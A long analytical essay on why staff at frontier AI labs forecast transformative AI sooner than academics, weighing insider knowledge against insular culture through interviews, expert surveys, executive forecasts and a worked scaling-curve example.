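# Why staff at frontier AI companies expect transformative AI sooner than academics do: insider knowledge or insular culture

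## The two explanations and what each one claims

Many people who work at the leading AI companies expect AI to transform the economy or take over AI research within a few years. University AI researchers tend to expect this later. There are two common explanations. One is that company staff know things outsiders don't, because they see unreleased models and internal measurements. The other is that they belong to a small, like-minded community centred on San Francisco, whose members confirm one another's views. Officials and funders who act on these forecasts need to know how far each explanation is right, because a forecast based on private evidence deserves more weight than one based on local opinion.

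### What people are forecasting

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the usual examples. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), who interviewed 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, also counted Meta and xAI. Lab staff here means these companies' employees other than their chief executives. Chief executives speak to investors and governments on the company's behalf, so their public forecasts are poor evidence of what the staff believe.

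A timeline is a person's forecast of when AI will reach some stated level. Most people give it as a median, the date by which they think the event is as likely as not to have happened. Someone with a median of 2030 thinks there is an even chance that it comes later or never. Two people can share that median and still disagree a good deal, if one gives a 10% chance of the event by 2027 and the other gives 35%.

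The larger source of confusion is the event being forecast. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that matches people at most cognitive work, but there is no agreed test for it. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, mostly avoids the term because experts use it in such different ways. The forecasting site Metaculus defines AGI by four conditions, including general robotic ability. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argues that this definition is both too strict and too loose. An AI that could do most remote office jobs might fail because it lacked robotic skills, while an AI that passed might still be unable to do those jobs or help automate research.

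Automated AI research is a different event, in which AI does the work of AI researchers, including designing its successors. Forecasters single it out because it could speed up everything that follows. Here too, the wording can move the forecast date by years. Field and colleagues asked their interviewees about systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models, and chose this over a stricter definition on which AI could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Today's coding assistants arguably meet the looser definition already. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) addresses this by dating separate milestones. One is the Automated Coder, which the project defines as AI so useful for coding that the leading company would sooner fire its human software engineers than give it up. Another, much more demanding, is AI at least as good as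 the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy or society on the scale of the Industrial Revolution. Such a change depends on customers, regulators and hospitals as well as on models. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, discuss one reason for delay that Narayanan had put forward earlier. Products such as self-driving cars improve by failing in real conditions, so developers have to wait for those failures, and the public may not want to be the test subjects.

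A lab researcher who expects automated AI research in 2028 and a professor who expects transformative AI in 2045 may not disagree, because they are forecasting different events. Even one group can give very different dates for events that sound alike. The published AI researchers whose answers 80,000 Hours reviewed gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at every task by 2047, but only a 20% chance that it would automate every occupation by 2079.

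### Insider knowledge

The best-known version of the insider's case is *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay that Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on the Superalignment team, which studied how to control AI more capable than people. Aschenbrenner (2024) guessed that only a few hundred people could see what was coming, and that most of these worked at the labs or lived in San Francisco. He said that others had called them crazy a few years before, but that they had trusted the trendlines and so had foreseen the advances since then.

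Insider knowledge explains the gap best if it includes more than early access to the next product. Lab staff use models before the public does, and they see the results of unpublished experiments, including failures. They have also watched progress up close. A former lab scientist told Field and colleagues that people inside remember the old arguments for why progress would stall and how those arguments proved false. If all this is so, lab staff have good reason to expect transformative AI sooner, and outsiders would be right to move their own estimates closer to those of lab staff, even without seeing the evidence.

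The claim is still current. In November 2026, Parekh (2026) relayed an Axios report in the newsletter *AI: Reset to Zero*. According to the report, which was based on more than two dozen sources, many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies could safely release their most capable internal models. This belief is about danger rather than timelines, but it does suggest that staff are seeing something the public cannot.

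Aschenbrenner's own argument, though, relies on little inside information. In the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* he counts orders of magnitude, or multiplications by ten. The computing power used to train leading models had been growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, roughly threefold, according to public estimates he used from the research group Epoch AI. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computing, added about as much again. He projected that in the four years after GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, larger computers would add two or perhaps three orders of magnitude and better algorithms about two. At the top of that range, "effective compute" would grow about 100,000-fold. He judged that a jump of similar size had taken models from the level of a preschooler (GPT-2, in 2019) to that of a bright high-school student (GPT-4). He argued that another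 such jump, together with fixes that turn chatbots into agents able to carry out long tasks, could plausibly yield an AI able to do an AI researcher's job by 2027.

Private evidence matters at one step of Aschenbrenner's argument. The labs had already trained on much of the usable text on the internet, and he granted that progress would level off without something new. To explain why he expected something new, he offered an intuitive argument about how people learn from textbooks and cited the confidence of insiders, quoting a podcast remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He noted that the research results themselves were proprietary.

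In a note at the end of the introduction to "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner lists his sources as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field, and "SF-gossip", and thanks a number of lab researchers for formative discussions. The essay can therefore be read as a former employee vouching for what the labs know, which supports the insider-knowledge explanation, or as a record of what a circle of friends in San Francisco had been telling each other, which supports the insular-culture explanation. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (Axios, 2024) praised it in terms close to the second reading, as a synthesis of high-level Silicon Valley conversations.

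In the main reply, *Is AI progress slowing down?* (December 2024), Narayanan, Ströbl and Kapoor argued that people should stop deferring to insiders. They accepted that companies have private information, such as the performance of unreleased models. But they put the resulting advantage at a few months at most, because many companies were close to the state of the art and some published their models and methods. A few months is minor in a forecast that looks three years ahead. They also saw no reason to defer to insiders' technical expertise, since universities have as much of it and the forecasts are mostly crude extrapolation. When whistleblowers came forward, they argued, what they knew about the models' capability and safety turned out to be mostly the same speculation that everyone else relied on. They weighed these small advantages against a commercial motive to exaggerate.

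This is a strong reply if private evidence only adds one more point to a public trend, because a few months' lead is then worth little. The lead is worth more if the evidence shows whether someone has overcome an obstacle such as the shortage of data, because that affects what to expect for many years afterwards. The few-months figure is also a 2024 estimate, and it would grow if labs kept their best models to themselves for longer, as 17 of the 25 people interviewed by Field and colleagues expected. Most of the essay's examples also concern company leaders. Its case for a commercial motive, for instance, relies on Ilya Sutskever, who left OpenAI to run his own start-up. Engineers with no investors to persuade are in a different position, though they aren't always disinterested.

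Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, argued that if the labs have results that answer the known objections, they should publish them for others to check, and that until they do, everyone should treat those objections as unanswered. He cited Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, who had said that the company's internal models were not far ahead of what the public could use for free. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising an investment fund based on his thesis. Kannegieter's technical objections, including that language models cannot reason, date from 2024, but his argument for publication doesn't depend on them.

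### Insular culture

Lab staff might converge on early dates even if they had no private evidence. They hear the same arguments from colleagues, housemates and the people who fund their friends' research, and each person can mistake the others' confidence for independent support. In the extreme case, which economists call an information cascade, people follow earlier opinions and disregard their own evidence, so further agreement adds no information. Nobody has to lie for this to happen, and the circle is small enough for it. *What I saw around the Curve, 2026* (Pariser, 2026) describes an annual conference in Berkeley where a few hundred lab executives, researchers, safety activists and funders meet, along with some politicians and journalists.

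Jessica Taylor, a former AI safety researcher, made an early and forceful version of the complaint before ChatGPT existed. In *The AI Timelines Scam* (2019), Taylor argued that social and financial pressures were pushing forecasts toward dates that were too early. The first argument was that founders who promise a great deal soon raise more money. The Human Brain Project, for example, won 1.3 billion euros from the European Union after its leader predicted in 2009 that it would simulate a human brain within ten years.

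The more original part of the argument concerned secrecy. Taylor had taken part in conversations where people feared that a rival would build AGI soon and concluded that their own side must build it first and keep its strategy discussions private. When the grounds for a short timeline are secret, outsiders can't find any mistakes in them. They can only decide whether to trust the speaker, and those who do and repeat the date to others add to the number of people stating it without adding evidence. One participant in the online discussion *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* recalled a private talk in 2018 by people close to Open Philanthropy, a large funder of AI safety work. The speakers wanted to take short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared others would hear that AI was important but not that it was dangerous.

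Researchers can have an honest reason for not explaining their forecasts. If a researcher expects AGI soon because two techniques would work well together, explaining the forecast reveals the combination. In the debate over Taylor's essay, one suggested compromise was for forecasters to publish their dates and state what share of their reasoning they were withholding, which would at least show readers how much they had to take on trust. Critics also objected that someone could write an equally persuasive essay about the pressures towards late dates. And Taylor's targets were technology executives and people worried about AI risk, so applying the argument to lab staff who had used an unreleased model takes a further step.

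Yann LeCun, who long led AI research at Meta, argues both that AI labs follow one another and that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, offer no path to human-level intelligence. The French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reported that at the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, he said the labs poach the same engineers and chase the same benchmarks, so none can risk deviating. He called the result a monoculture built on "a bit of a delusion". Earlier that year, in a New York Times article that DT Next reprinted, he spoke of a "herd effect" in Silicon Valley. He could be right about the herd effect even if he is wrong about large language models. LeCun has since left Meta, and his new company, AMI Labs, is pursuing a rival approach and stands to gain if the labs are wrong.

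### The cause of a belief and its truth

A belief that spread through social pressure can still be correct, though people on both sides often treat an explanation of why staff hold a belief as settling whether it is true. The pressures Taylor described in 2019 may well have been real, but people who thought AI was underrated at the time were more accurate than most who thought it was overrated. Published researchers, who were further from those pressures, underestimated AI progress. As late as 2022, according to 80,000 Hours, they didn't expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027, and it could do so by 2024 at the latest.

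Private data can mislead as well. Self-driving car companies had test results that no outsider could see, and the industry was too optimistic for most of a decade. Narayanan and colleagues describe something similar in 2024, when AI leaders with full access to their own training runs gave assurances that larger models would keep delivering for years, until news reports revealed that three leading developers had run into trouble with their next ones. (The same authors thought it premature to declare scaling dead.)

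The cause of a belief still matters because it determines how much a person's opinion should add to the public evidence. If five hundred lab employees reached similar dates from partly separate observations, their agreement is informative. If most of them took the date from a few respected colleagues, their agreement is only about as informative as those few opinions. Discovering that would be a reason to give less weight to the number of employees who agree and return to the arguments, but not a reason to adopt later dates.

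The two explanations can both be true. An employee can see a striking internal result and then talk it up among people who already agree. Outside forecasters in effect assume a mixture of the two. The *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* notes that some respected company researchers expect automated AI research sooner than it forecasts, but gives their views only some weight because many other researchers have longer timelines. Belonging to the community doesn't determine a person's forecast either. In October 2025, Andrej Karpathy, who helped lead OpenAI in its early years, put AGI about a decade away and dismissed current AI agents as "slop" (Fortune, 2025). Two months later, by Wiblin's account, he had completely reversed his opinion of the agents, though that opinion concerns current tools, not when AGI will arrive.

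Either of two other causes could produce a gap without private evidence or pressure from colleagues. People who already expect AGI soon may be more likely to join the labs, and lab staff may gain from the belief, through investment in their company or their own pay.

Academics' later dates also need explaining, since academic culture may influence them. A professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of that culture, where people who don't criticise seem not to know enough. Another interviewee said that anyone who raises an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". A lab scientist contrasted the open discussion at work with a university setting where people fear for their funding. The sample was small and not random, so these remarks show that such pressures exist, but not how much they affect forecasts.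 If they do push academics' dates later, some of the gap comes from insular culture at universities.

The first step in deciding how much weight to give lab staff's forecasts is to ask both groups the same question, since some of the gap may disappear once they are forecasting the same event. The next is to estimate how far ahead lab staff can see, how strongly their community influences its members' views, and how much recruitment and pay contribute. Those estimates alone won't separate the two explanations, because most lab staff have both inside access and like-minded friends. Better evidence can come from people who have only one of these, and from the record of who changed their minds first and who turned out to be right.

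## How large the gap between lab staff and academics is

In January 2025 Dario Amodei of Anthropic predicted that AI would be better than almost all people at almost everything by 2026 or 2027. The median forecast of published researchers in a 2023 survey was 2047, about twenty years later. This compares one executive with many researchers, and a 2025 forecast with a 2023 survey, so it doesn't show how far apart ordinary lab employees and professors would be if asked the same question at the same time.

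A few research groups have come closer to that comparison, but their results conflict. Interviewers found a clear divide between lab staff and academics, while survey researchers found hardly any.

### What researchers told interviewers

Field and colleagues came closest to questioning lab staff directly. They invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, each for 40 to 60 minutes, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier labs and four had left one. Nine were academics: three professors, a postdoctoral fellow and five PhD students. The other five came from large technology companies, a start-up and nonprofits. The sample is large for this kind of work, since two earlier interview studies on automating AI research covered eight and five researchers, but it is very small for measuring a difference between groups.

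The interviewers asked whether participants saw a clear path to automated AI research or major obstacles. Current lab staff mostly saw a clear path and thought steady improvement of existing methods would be enough. The academics' answers varied more, and several expected progress to require a conceptual breakthrough. Former lab staff gave mixed answers. Participants from other companies and nonprofits mostly saw major obstacles.

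One lab scientist explained the clear path with public numbers from METR, a nonprofit that tracks the length of software tasks AI agents can complete about half the time. METR measures length by how many hours a skilled person would need. That length had doubled roughly every four months since 2024, and the scientist thought that perhaps five more doublings would bring it to 40 hours, a working week. At that rate, five doublings would take 20 months, until about the spring of 2027. A PhD student, by contrast, doubted that current language models could produce ideas that change the direction of a field, partly because nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will.

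But affiliation only loosely predicted opinion. One professor saw no obstacle to AI doing the work of a PhD student. The doubting PhD student still expected AI to make pre-training, the first stage of building a language model, significantly more efficient within a year or two. Participants also agreed on many points. Seventeen described much the same progression from coding assistant to independent researcher, and 20 named automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could improve itself.

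The interviewers did not ask for a date in any of the 14 questions on their list. A scientist who sees a clear path probably expects transformative AI sooner than a professor who sees obstacles, but the interviews don't show whether the difference is three years or thirty.

Participants attributed the divide partly to lab scientists' memory of failed objections and academics' fear for their reputations and funding. Several also described what people talk about at work. Every participant at a frontier lab reported regular internal discussions of AI that improves itself. One said that leaders raised worries about it themselves and encouraged staff to think about them, and another said that even colleagues who don't believe in AGI join the discussions. The subject seems to come up much less at universities. A PhD student thought that most AI researchers never consider it, and a lab scientist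 found it ironic that academics seemed less "clued in" than many politicians.

Such discussions could spread evidence through a company or simply spread a belief, so they fit both the insider-knowledge and insular-culture explanations. Lab staff also mentioned that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the labs. More sceptical participants pointed out that labs have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, whereas academics answer to reviewers.

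Where people live may affect their expectations as much as who employs them. A professor in China reported that people there think an intelligence explosion is impossible or years away, and that Chinese AI companies care mainly about applications that make money. Participants with a European perspective described similar scepticism. This evidence is only a handful of remarks, and Field and colleagues call it speculative. But if the remarks are typical, part of the apparent gap between labs and universities is a gap between Silicon Valley and the rest of the world.

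The sample could make the gap look larger or smaller than it is. Ten of the 25 came through recommendations from other participants or through contacts from ML Alignment & Theory Scholars, a research programme in Berkeley that also funded the study. If most of the lab staff came by that route, they may think about self-improving AI more than their colleagues do, which would exaggerate the gap. The other 15 came from papers and workshops on subjects such as AI that improves itself or helps with research. The academics among them were probably more interested in self-improving AI than most professors are, so the study may understate the gap.

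The analysis has weaknesses too. The first author devised the categories alone, and nobody measured whether a second reader would have sorted the answers the same way. For the charts that compare employers, the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify each transcript. Their sample prompt included the participant's type of employer, which could have led Claude to read ambiguous answers from frontier lab staff as confident ones. The counts also depend on who did the counting. In the abstract, 17 of 25 participants expected the best models to stay internal, while in the main text, half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly expected the labs to keep them internal.

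### The same question for everyone

In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked several groups for numerical forecasts of the same event. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the American public. The survey took eight hours on average.

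Participants read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do by the end of 2030, whether or not anyone had put it to use. In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant that can do about half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days. In the rapid scenario, AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks, and autonomous AI researchers can do years of work in months or days. Participants then gave the probability that a panel of experts would judge each scenario the best match to reality.

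The averages were close together:

| Group | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | Middle half of answers for rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI company staff and policy researchers | 38.1% | 45.9% | 16.1% | 5–20% |
| Economists | 38.6% | 47.4% | 14.0% | 6.7–20% |
| Superforecasters | 45.0% | 42.4% | 12.6% | 5–15% |
| American public | 40.8% | 41.0% | 18.1% | 5–25% |

Karger and colleagues combine company staff with policy researchers in most of their analyses and call them "AI experts". These experts gave rapid progress a probability about two percentage points higher than the economists did, and the public gave it a higher probability than either group. Forecasts differed far more within each group than between them, so knowing whether a person worked in AI or economics would help little in predicting their forecast. A quarter of the AI experts gave the slow scenario a probability of 16.5% or less,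 and another quarter gave it 60% or more.

This is what Karger and colleagues mean when they conclude that differences between groups are small compared with the disagreement within them. They also analyzed why forecasts of economic growth vary so much. The variation comes from each person's own uncertainty and from disagreement between people, and either can be about which scenario will happen or about growth within that scenario. In the economists' forecasts for 2030, people's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario accounted for 79% of the variation, and disagreement about it accounted for 16%. Disagreement about which scenario was likely accounted for only 0.3%, and for 0.5% in the AI experts' forecasts.

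So when these forecasters disagree about growth, they mostly disagree about how the economy would respond to AI, and hardly at all about how fast AI will improve. But the breakdown compares individuals within a group, not lab staff with academics. The scenarios are also so broad that two people who both expect rapid progress may picture very different AI systems. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but, based on participants' written reasons, think the effect was limited.

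The groups differed more over the consequences. The median economist expected the American economy to grow 3.5% a year in the years before 2050 if AI progress were rapid, while the median AI expert expected 5.3%. A survey about transformative AI would therefore probably find a wider gap than one about what AI can do, even with the same respondents.

The combined category's average could understate how likely company staff think rapid progress is, because the 27 company employees make up just over half of it. If the policy researchers gave rapid progress the same 14% as the economists, the company staff averaged about 18%. If the policy researchers averaged only 5%, the staff averaged about 26%. That would be a real difference, but the staff would still consider rapid progress by 2030 much less likely than not.

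The sample is a more serious problem. The company employees came from two pools, one covering leading model developers and the other covering heavily funded AI companies, many of which are not frontier labs. The researchers sent these pools about 2,200 invitations, counting duplicates, and 30 people completed the survey. Employees who are able and willing to spend eight hours on a forecasting exercise for $100 an hour may not be typical of their companies. The academics aren't the obvious comparison either, because they are economists, and the claim that academics expect AGI later is usually about people who study AI.

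### A standing panel of experts

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute has run since June 2025, includes university AI researchers. It began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists, along with 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. A little over half of the computer scientists were professors, and most of the rest were early-career researchers or held other research posts.

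"Industry" is again a loose category. Karger and colleagues, who compared their own sample with the panel, report that 20 of the 76 industry members worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia, and Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker. Another 21 had worked on a leading model or belonged to another major AI company. The industry members were also unusually eminent, with a median of 9,100 citations, compared with 2,200 for the economists. Such scientists may have more in common with professors than with young engineers at their own companies.

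After the first three waves of questions, the organisers compared every pair of expert groups on every question where one answer clearly implied faster progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, when chance alone would produce about 20. The organisers concluded that computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists largely expected the same future, and that this cast doubt on the popular idea that AI company employees are more optimistic.

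That conclusion is sound for the panel's industry members but weaker for lab staff. If the 20 employees of the five leading companies differed from everyone else by 20 percentage points on some question, the industry average would move by only about five points. Disagreement within the groups would make a shift that small hard to detect. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) attributes about half of the variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between experts and the other half to each expert's own uncertainty.

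A difference appeared in February 2026, when the panel answered a shortened version of the survey by Karger and colleagues. The median AI expert, again from industry or policy, gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, compared with 20% for the median economist and 15% for the median computer scientist. This is the closest these surveys come to comparing industry with academic AI research, and the eight-point gap between AI experts and computer scientists is in the expected direction. But the two groups' answers overlap heavily. The middle half of AI experts gave between 12% and 30%, and the middle half of computer scientists between 10% and 25%.

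Although the computer scientists were cautious on some other questions, they forecast the fastest American economic growth if rapid progress arrived by 2030, with a median of 5% a year, against 4% for the AI experts and 3% for the economists. Grouping the computer scientists and economists together as "academics" therefore hides differences between their forecasts that were at least as large as those between either group and the AI experts.

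Estimates also differed more between the two surveys than between the groups within each. Economists on the panel gave rapid progress a median probability of 20%, twice the 10% given by economists in the other survey. The gap between economists and AI experts was no larger than five percentage points in either survey. Karger and colleagues suggest that the panel's higher numbers may reflect its different membership or developments in the few months between the surveys.

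### An error in the first report

The panel's early results, published in November 2025, included a misleading claim that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030 and a 28% chance of slow progress. The forum post *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* pointed out that the question had asked experts what percentage of the panel would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match, not how likely each scenario was.

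A predicted share of votes is different from a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be 90% sure that the candidate will win. Similarly, an expert who feels certain that progress will be moderate might still expect a quarter of the panel to call it rapid. That expert should answer 25% for the rapid scenario, despite thinking it has almost no chance of happening.

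A co-author of the report defended the design, arguing that nobody can settle objectively whether a scenario has come true, so the organisers ask for forecasts of the panel's future opinion, which they can score and reward. The institute still corrected its wording within weeks, and now reports that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

The mistake probably shrank the gap between groups, because everyone was forecasting the opinion of the same panel. A lab employee who was sure of rapid progress still had to guess how many sceptical panellists would agree, and a sceptical professor had to allow for the enthusiasts. The error can't explain the whole pattern, though, since most of the panel's questions concern measurable things such as test scores or electricity use, and the groups gave similar answers to those too.

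The post's author also objected that even the slow scenario describes a great deal of progress and that no option described stagnation. The report's author replied that respondents only had to choose the closest match, and that some of them thought the slow scenario had already happened. The three options still hide differences at the extremes. The slow scenario is the closest match for people who expect AI to stall as well as those who expect modest improvement, and the rapid one is the closest match for people who expect superintelligence in 2028 as well as those who expect AI to barely reach the threshold in late 2030. If lab staff differ from academics mainly in how many of them hold extreme views, this question would miss much of the difference.

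### The panel's dates for AGI

In the panel's eighth wave, in April and May 2026, members forecast AGI directly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The forecast counts AGI as having arrived once a majority of panelists agree that such a system exists.

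The median expert gave an 80% probability that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the expert gave a 25% chance that it would happen by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

The 2050 median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. The experts therefore put the chance of AGI by 2050 at roughly 40%, half of the remaining 80%. If the probability rises evenly between 2050 and 2065, it would reach 50% in the late 2050s. This is an approximation, because medians from many people don't combine exactly. A footnote in the institute's article also gives a stricter definition of the event, with AI beating the top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would tend to come later.

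The 2050 median combines all the experts' answers, so it doesn't separate academics from industry staff. It does show that a panel with many company employees can have a median far later than the dates usually associated with the labs.

The institute used a different question, about AI's effect on society by 2040, to measure how opinion had changed since 2025. Panelists rated that effect on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank inventions by importance. Level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between the groups roughly halved. About three-quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast.

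### How the wording moves the answer

The best-known surveys of AI researchers, by Katja Grace and colleagues, show how much a date can depend on the question. Their 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered, gave a date of 2047 for AI that outperforms people at every task, but a median of 2116 for the automation of all human jobs. *The case for AGI by 2030* cites the later date as evidence of experts' caution. Yet a job is made up of tasks, so a machine that did every task better than people should be able to do every job. The author from the Forecasting Research Institute who replied to the forum post thought that people could reasonably dispute this, perhaps because a job may involve more than its list of tasks, but few people would expect that to explain a gap of 69 years.

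The timing of a survey matters as well. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that in 2022 the median forecast for when AI would outperform people at all tasks was 2060. Within a year, that date moved 13 years closer. 80,000 Hours takes this as a sign that ChatGPT surprised the researchers as much as everyone else.

How people express a probability can matter even more. The forum post about the panel describes a 2023 survey by the same institute on the risk of human extinction by 2100. When respondents answered with a percentage, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X", after seeing the odds of events such as a lightning strike, it was 1 in 15 million. The institute's author objected that very small probabilities are a special problem. That seems fair, and timeline forecasts are unlikely to vary by such a factor. But the effect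 would matter in a survey that asked lab staff and academics for the chance of AGI within two years, because many sceptics would put it close to zero.

The forecasts vary so much that a careless comparison can produce almost any gap. Comparing a lab researcher's date for automating software engineering with the date of 2116 for automating all jobs gives a gap of about 90 years, while comparing the AI experts and economists in the survey by Karger and colleagues gives a gap of two percentage points. The Grace surveys also don't give a purely academic date, because they sample people who publish papers, including lab researchers.

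### Executives and their employees

The most quoted forecasts from the labs come from the people who run them, including Amodei. Sam Altman of OpenAI said in January 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Donald Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029. Elon Musk of xAI thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single person's intelligence by the end of 2025. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind was more cautious, and in August 2025 estimated five to ten years, possibly closer to five.

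Nearly all of these dates are much earlier than the panel's. Hassabis's range ends in 2035, while the median expert gives AGI a one-in-four chance of arriving by 2039, assuming it arrives this century. The definitions differ, but probably not enough to explain so large a gap. Murphy and colleagues also found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of lab leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence.

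On the same panel, the industry members' forecasts as a group were hard to tell apart from the academics'. So the large, well-documented gap is between a few chief executives and nearly everyone these researchers surveyed, including many people who build AI for a living. Estimating lab staff's views from what Altman or Amodei has said will probably give dates that are too early.

At some labs, though, researchers may expect more from AI, and sooner, than the executives who deal with customers. A start-up founder told Field and colleagues that superintelligence is many researchers' main concern, while the companies have to think about raising another $20 billion a year.

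### How big the gap is

The interviews and the surveys conflict less than they seem to, because they asked about different things. Field and colleagues asked about automated AI research, while the rapid scenario requires much more, including robots that can help in any home or factory in the world. A lab scientist could expect AI to take over AI research by 2028 and still give that scenario a 15% chance because they doubt the robotics. Participants' written reasons in the survey by Karger and colleagues fit this explanation. Those who departed from the scenarios as written most often assumed faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robotics.

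People can also make similar forecasts for different reasons. In late 2025, the panel's experts and superforecasters gave much the same forecasts about AI research, but according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, their written reasons often conflicted deeply. Some attributed the boom in data centres to a financial bubble, and others to AI agents that would soon earn companies far more money. An interviewer would notice such a difference, but a survey that recorded only dates would miss it.

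Lab staff probably expect automated AI research sooner than academics do. The interviews support this, and the eight-point difference between AI experts and computer scientists in February 2026 is consistent with it. This evidence justifies only moderate confidence, because the interviews covered seven current lab employees and the February figure combines people in industry and policy. There is stronger evidence that the average difference is much smaller than the roughly twenty years between chief executives' forecasts and those in surveys of researchers. For that to be wrong, the frontier lab employees in two separate samples would have to be very unlike both their industry colleagues and the lab staff who didn't take part.

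We don't know how many years apart the two groups' forecasts are. Measuring the gap would require a random sample of frontier lab staff and a matching sample of university AI researchers, all answering the same precise question about automated AI research, anonymously and in the same month. The most recent answers cited here are from May 2026 and may be out of date, since researchers' median date has previously moved by more than a decade in a year.

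Insider knowledge or insular culture has to explain a modest average difference between lab staff and academics, which is largest on whether today's methods lead directly to automated AI research. Either explanation also has to allow for the wide disagreement among people who work in AI. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, a quarter of the AI experts gave rapid progress by 2030 a chance of 5% or less. If private evidence were decisive, or the pressure to conform overwhelming, the people exposed to it should mostly agree.

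## What lab staff learn before everyone else, and how much it is worth

Lab staff see a great deal that outsiders don't, but much of it has little bearing on when AI will reach a given level. A researcher who tries a chatbot a month early learns roughly what everyone else will know a month later. A researcher who finds out that a much cheaper way of training works may have good reason to move a forecast by years. The main kinds of private evidence differ in what they can show:

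| What staff can see | What it can show about timelines |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models | What AI can already do, before the public finds out |
| Internal test results | Whether progress has sped up or slowed, and which approaches have failed |
| Scaling curves | How well a larger model should predict text, before anyone trains it |
| Training methods | Whether there is a way round an obstacle, such as a shortage of text |
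| True training costs | How much progress came from larger computers and how much from better methods |
| Measurements of AI's help with research | Whether AI is already speeding up the development of AI |

### How a scaling curve works

A scaling curve is the closest thing the labs have to a forecasting tool. It usually tracks loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. During pre-training, a model assigns probabilities to possible next tokens, which are words or parts of words. The less probability it gives, on average, to the token that actually comes next, the higher its loss. Researchers measure loss on text kept out of the training data. Perplexity expresses the same quantity on a different scale.

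The simplest version of the curve is

L = E + A/C^b

where L is the loss and C is the computing power that goes into training. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited computing power, since nobody can predict text perfectly. The rest, A/C^b, is the avoidable part. A sets its size, and b sets how fast it shrinks as C grows.

Small training runs are enough to determine the three constants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a lab trains three small models, each with ten times the computing power of the one before, and measures losses of 2.50, 2.30 and 2.14. The first tenfold increase cut the loss by 0.20 and the second by 0.16, which is 80% as much. Under this formula, every tenfold increase leaves the same fraction of the avoidable loss, so that fraction must be 80%, which makes b about 0.097. The first increase therefore removed 20% of the avoidable loss. Since that 20% was 0.20,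 the avoidable loss started at 1.00, which is A if the smallest run counts as one unit of computing power. The other 1.50 of the first model's loss is E.

The lab now plans a run 10,000 times larger than its third one. That is four more tenfold increases, or six since the first model, so the avoidable loss should fall to 0.8^6, or about 0.26, and the predicted total loss is 1.76. This means the typical probability that the model gives to the right token should rise from about 8% for the smallest model to about 17%.

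The prediction is sensitive to small errors. If the third model's loss had been 2.15 instead of 2.14, the same steps would have given 1.84 for the large run. Labs therefore fit the curve to many runs and keep the training method as constant as they can.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a real case. OpenAI's researchers fitted a curve of this form to models trained with at most one ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. They predicted GPT-4's final loss shortly after its training began, without using any partial results, and came very close. Anyone at OpenAI who saw this knew months before GPT-4's release that the curve had held over a ten-thousandfold increase in computing power. Outsiders couldn't repeat the calculation because OpenAI withheld the model's size, training method and computing power, partly for competitive reasons.

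### From loss to useful abilities

To get a timeline from a scaling curve, a forecaster has to assume how fast computing power will grow and what loss a model needs before it can do, say, an AI researcher's job. Outsiders can estimate the growth in computing power reasonably well, but nobody inside or outside the labs knows the required loss.

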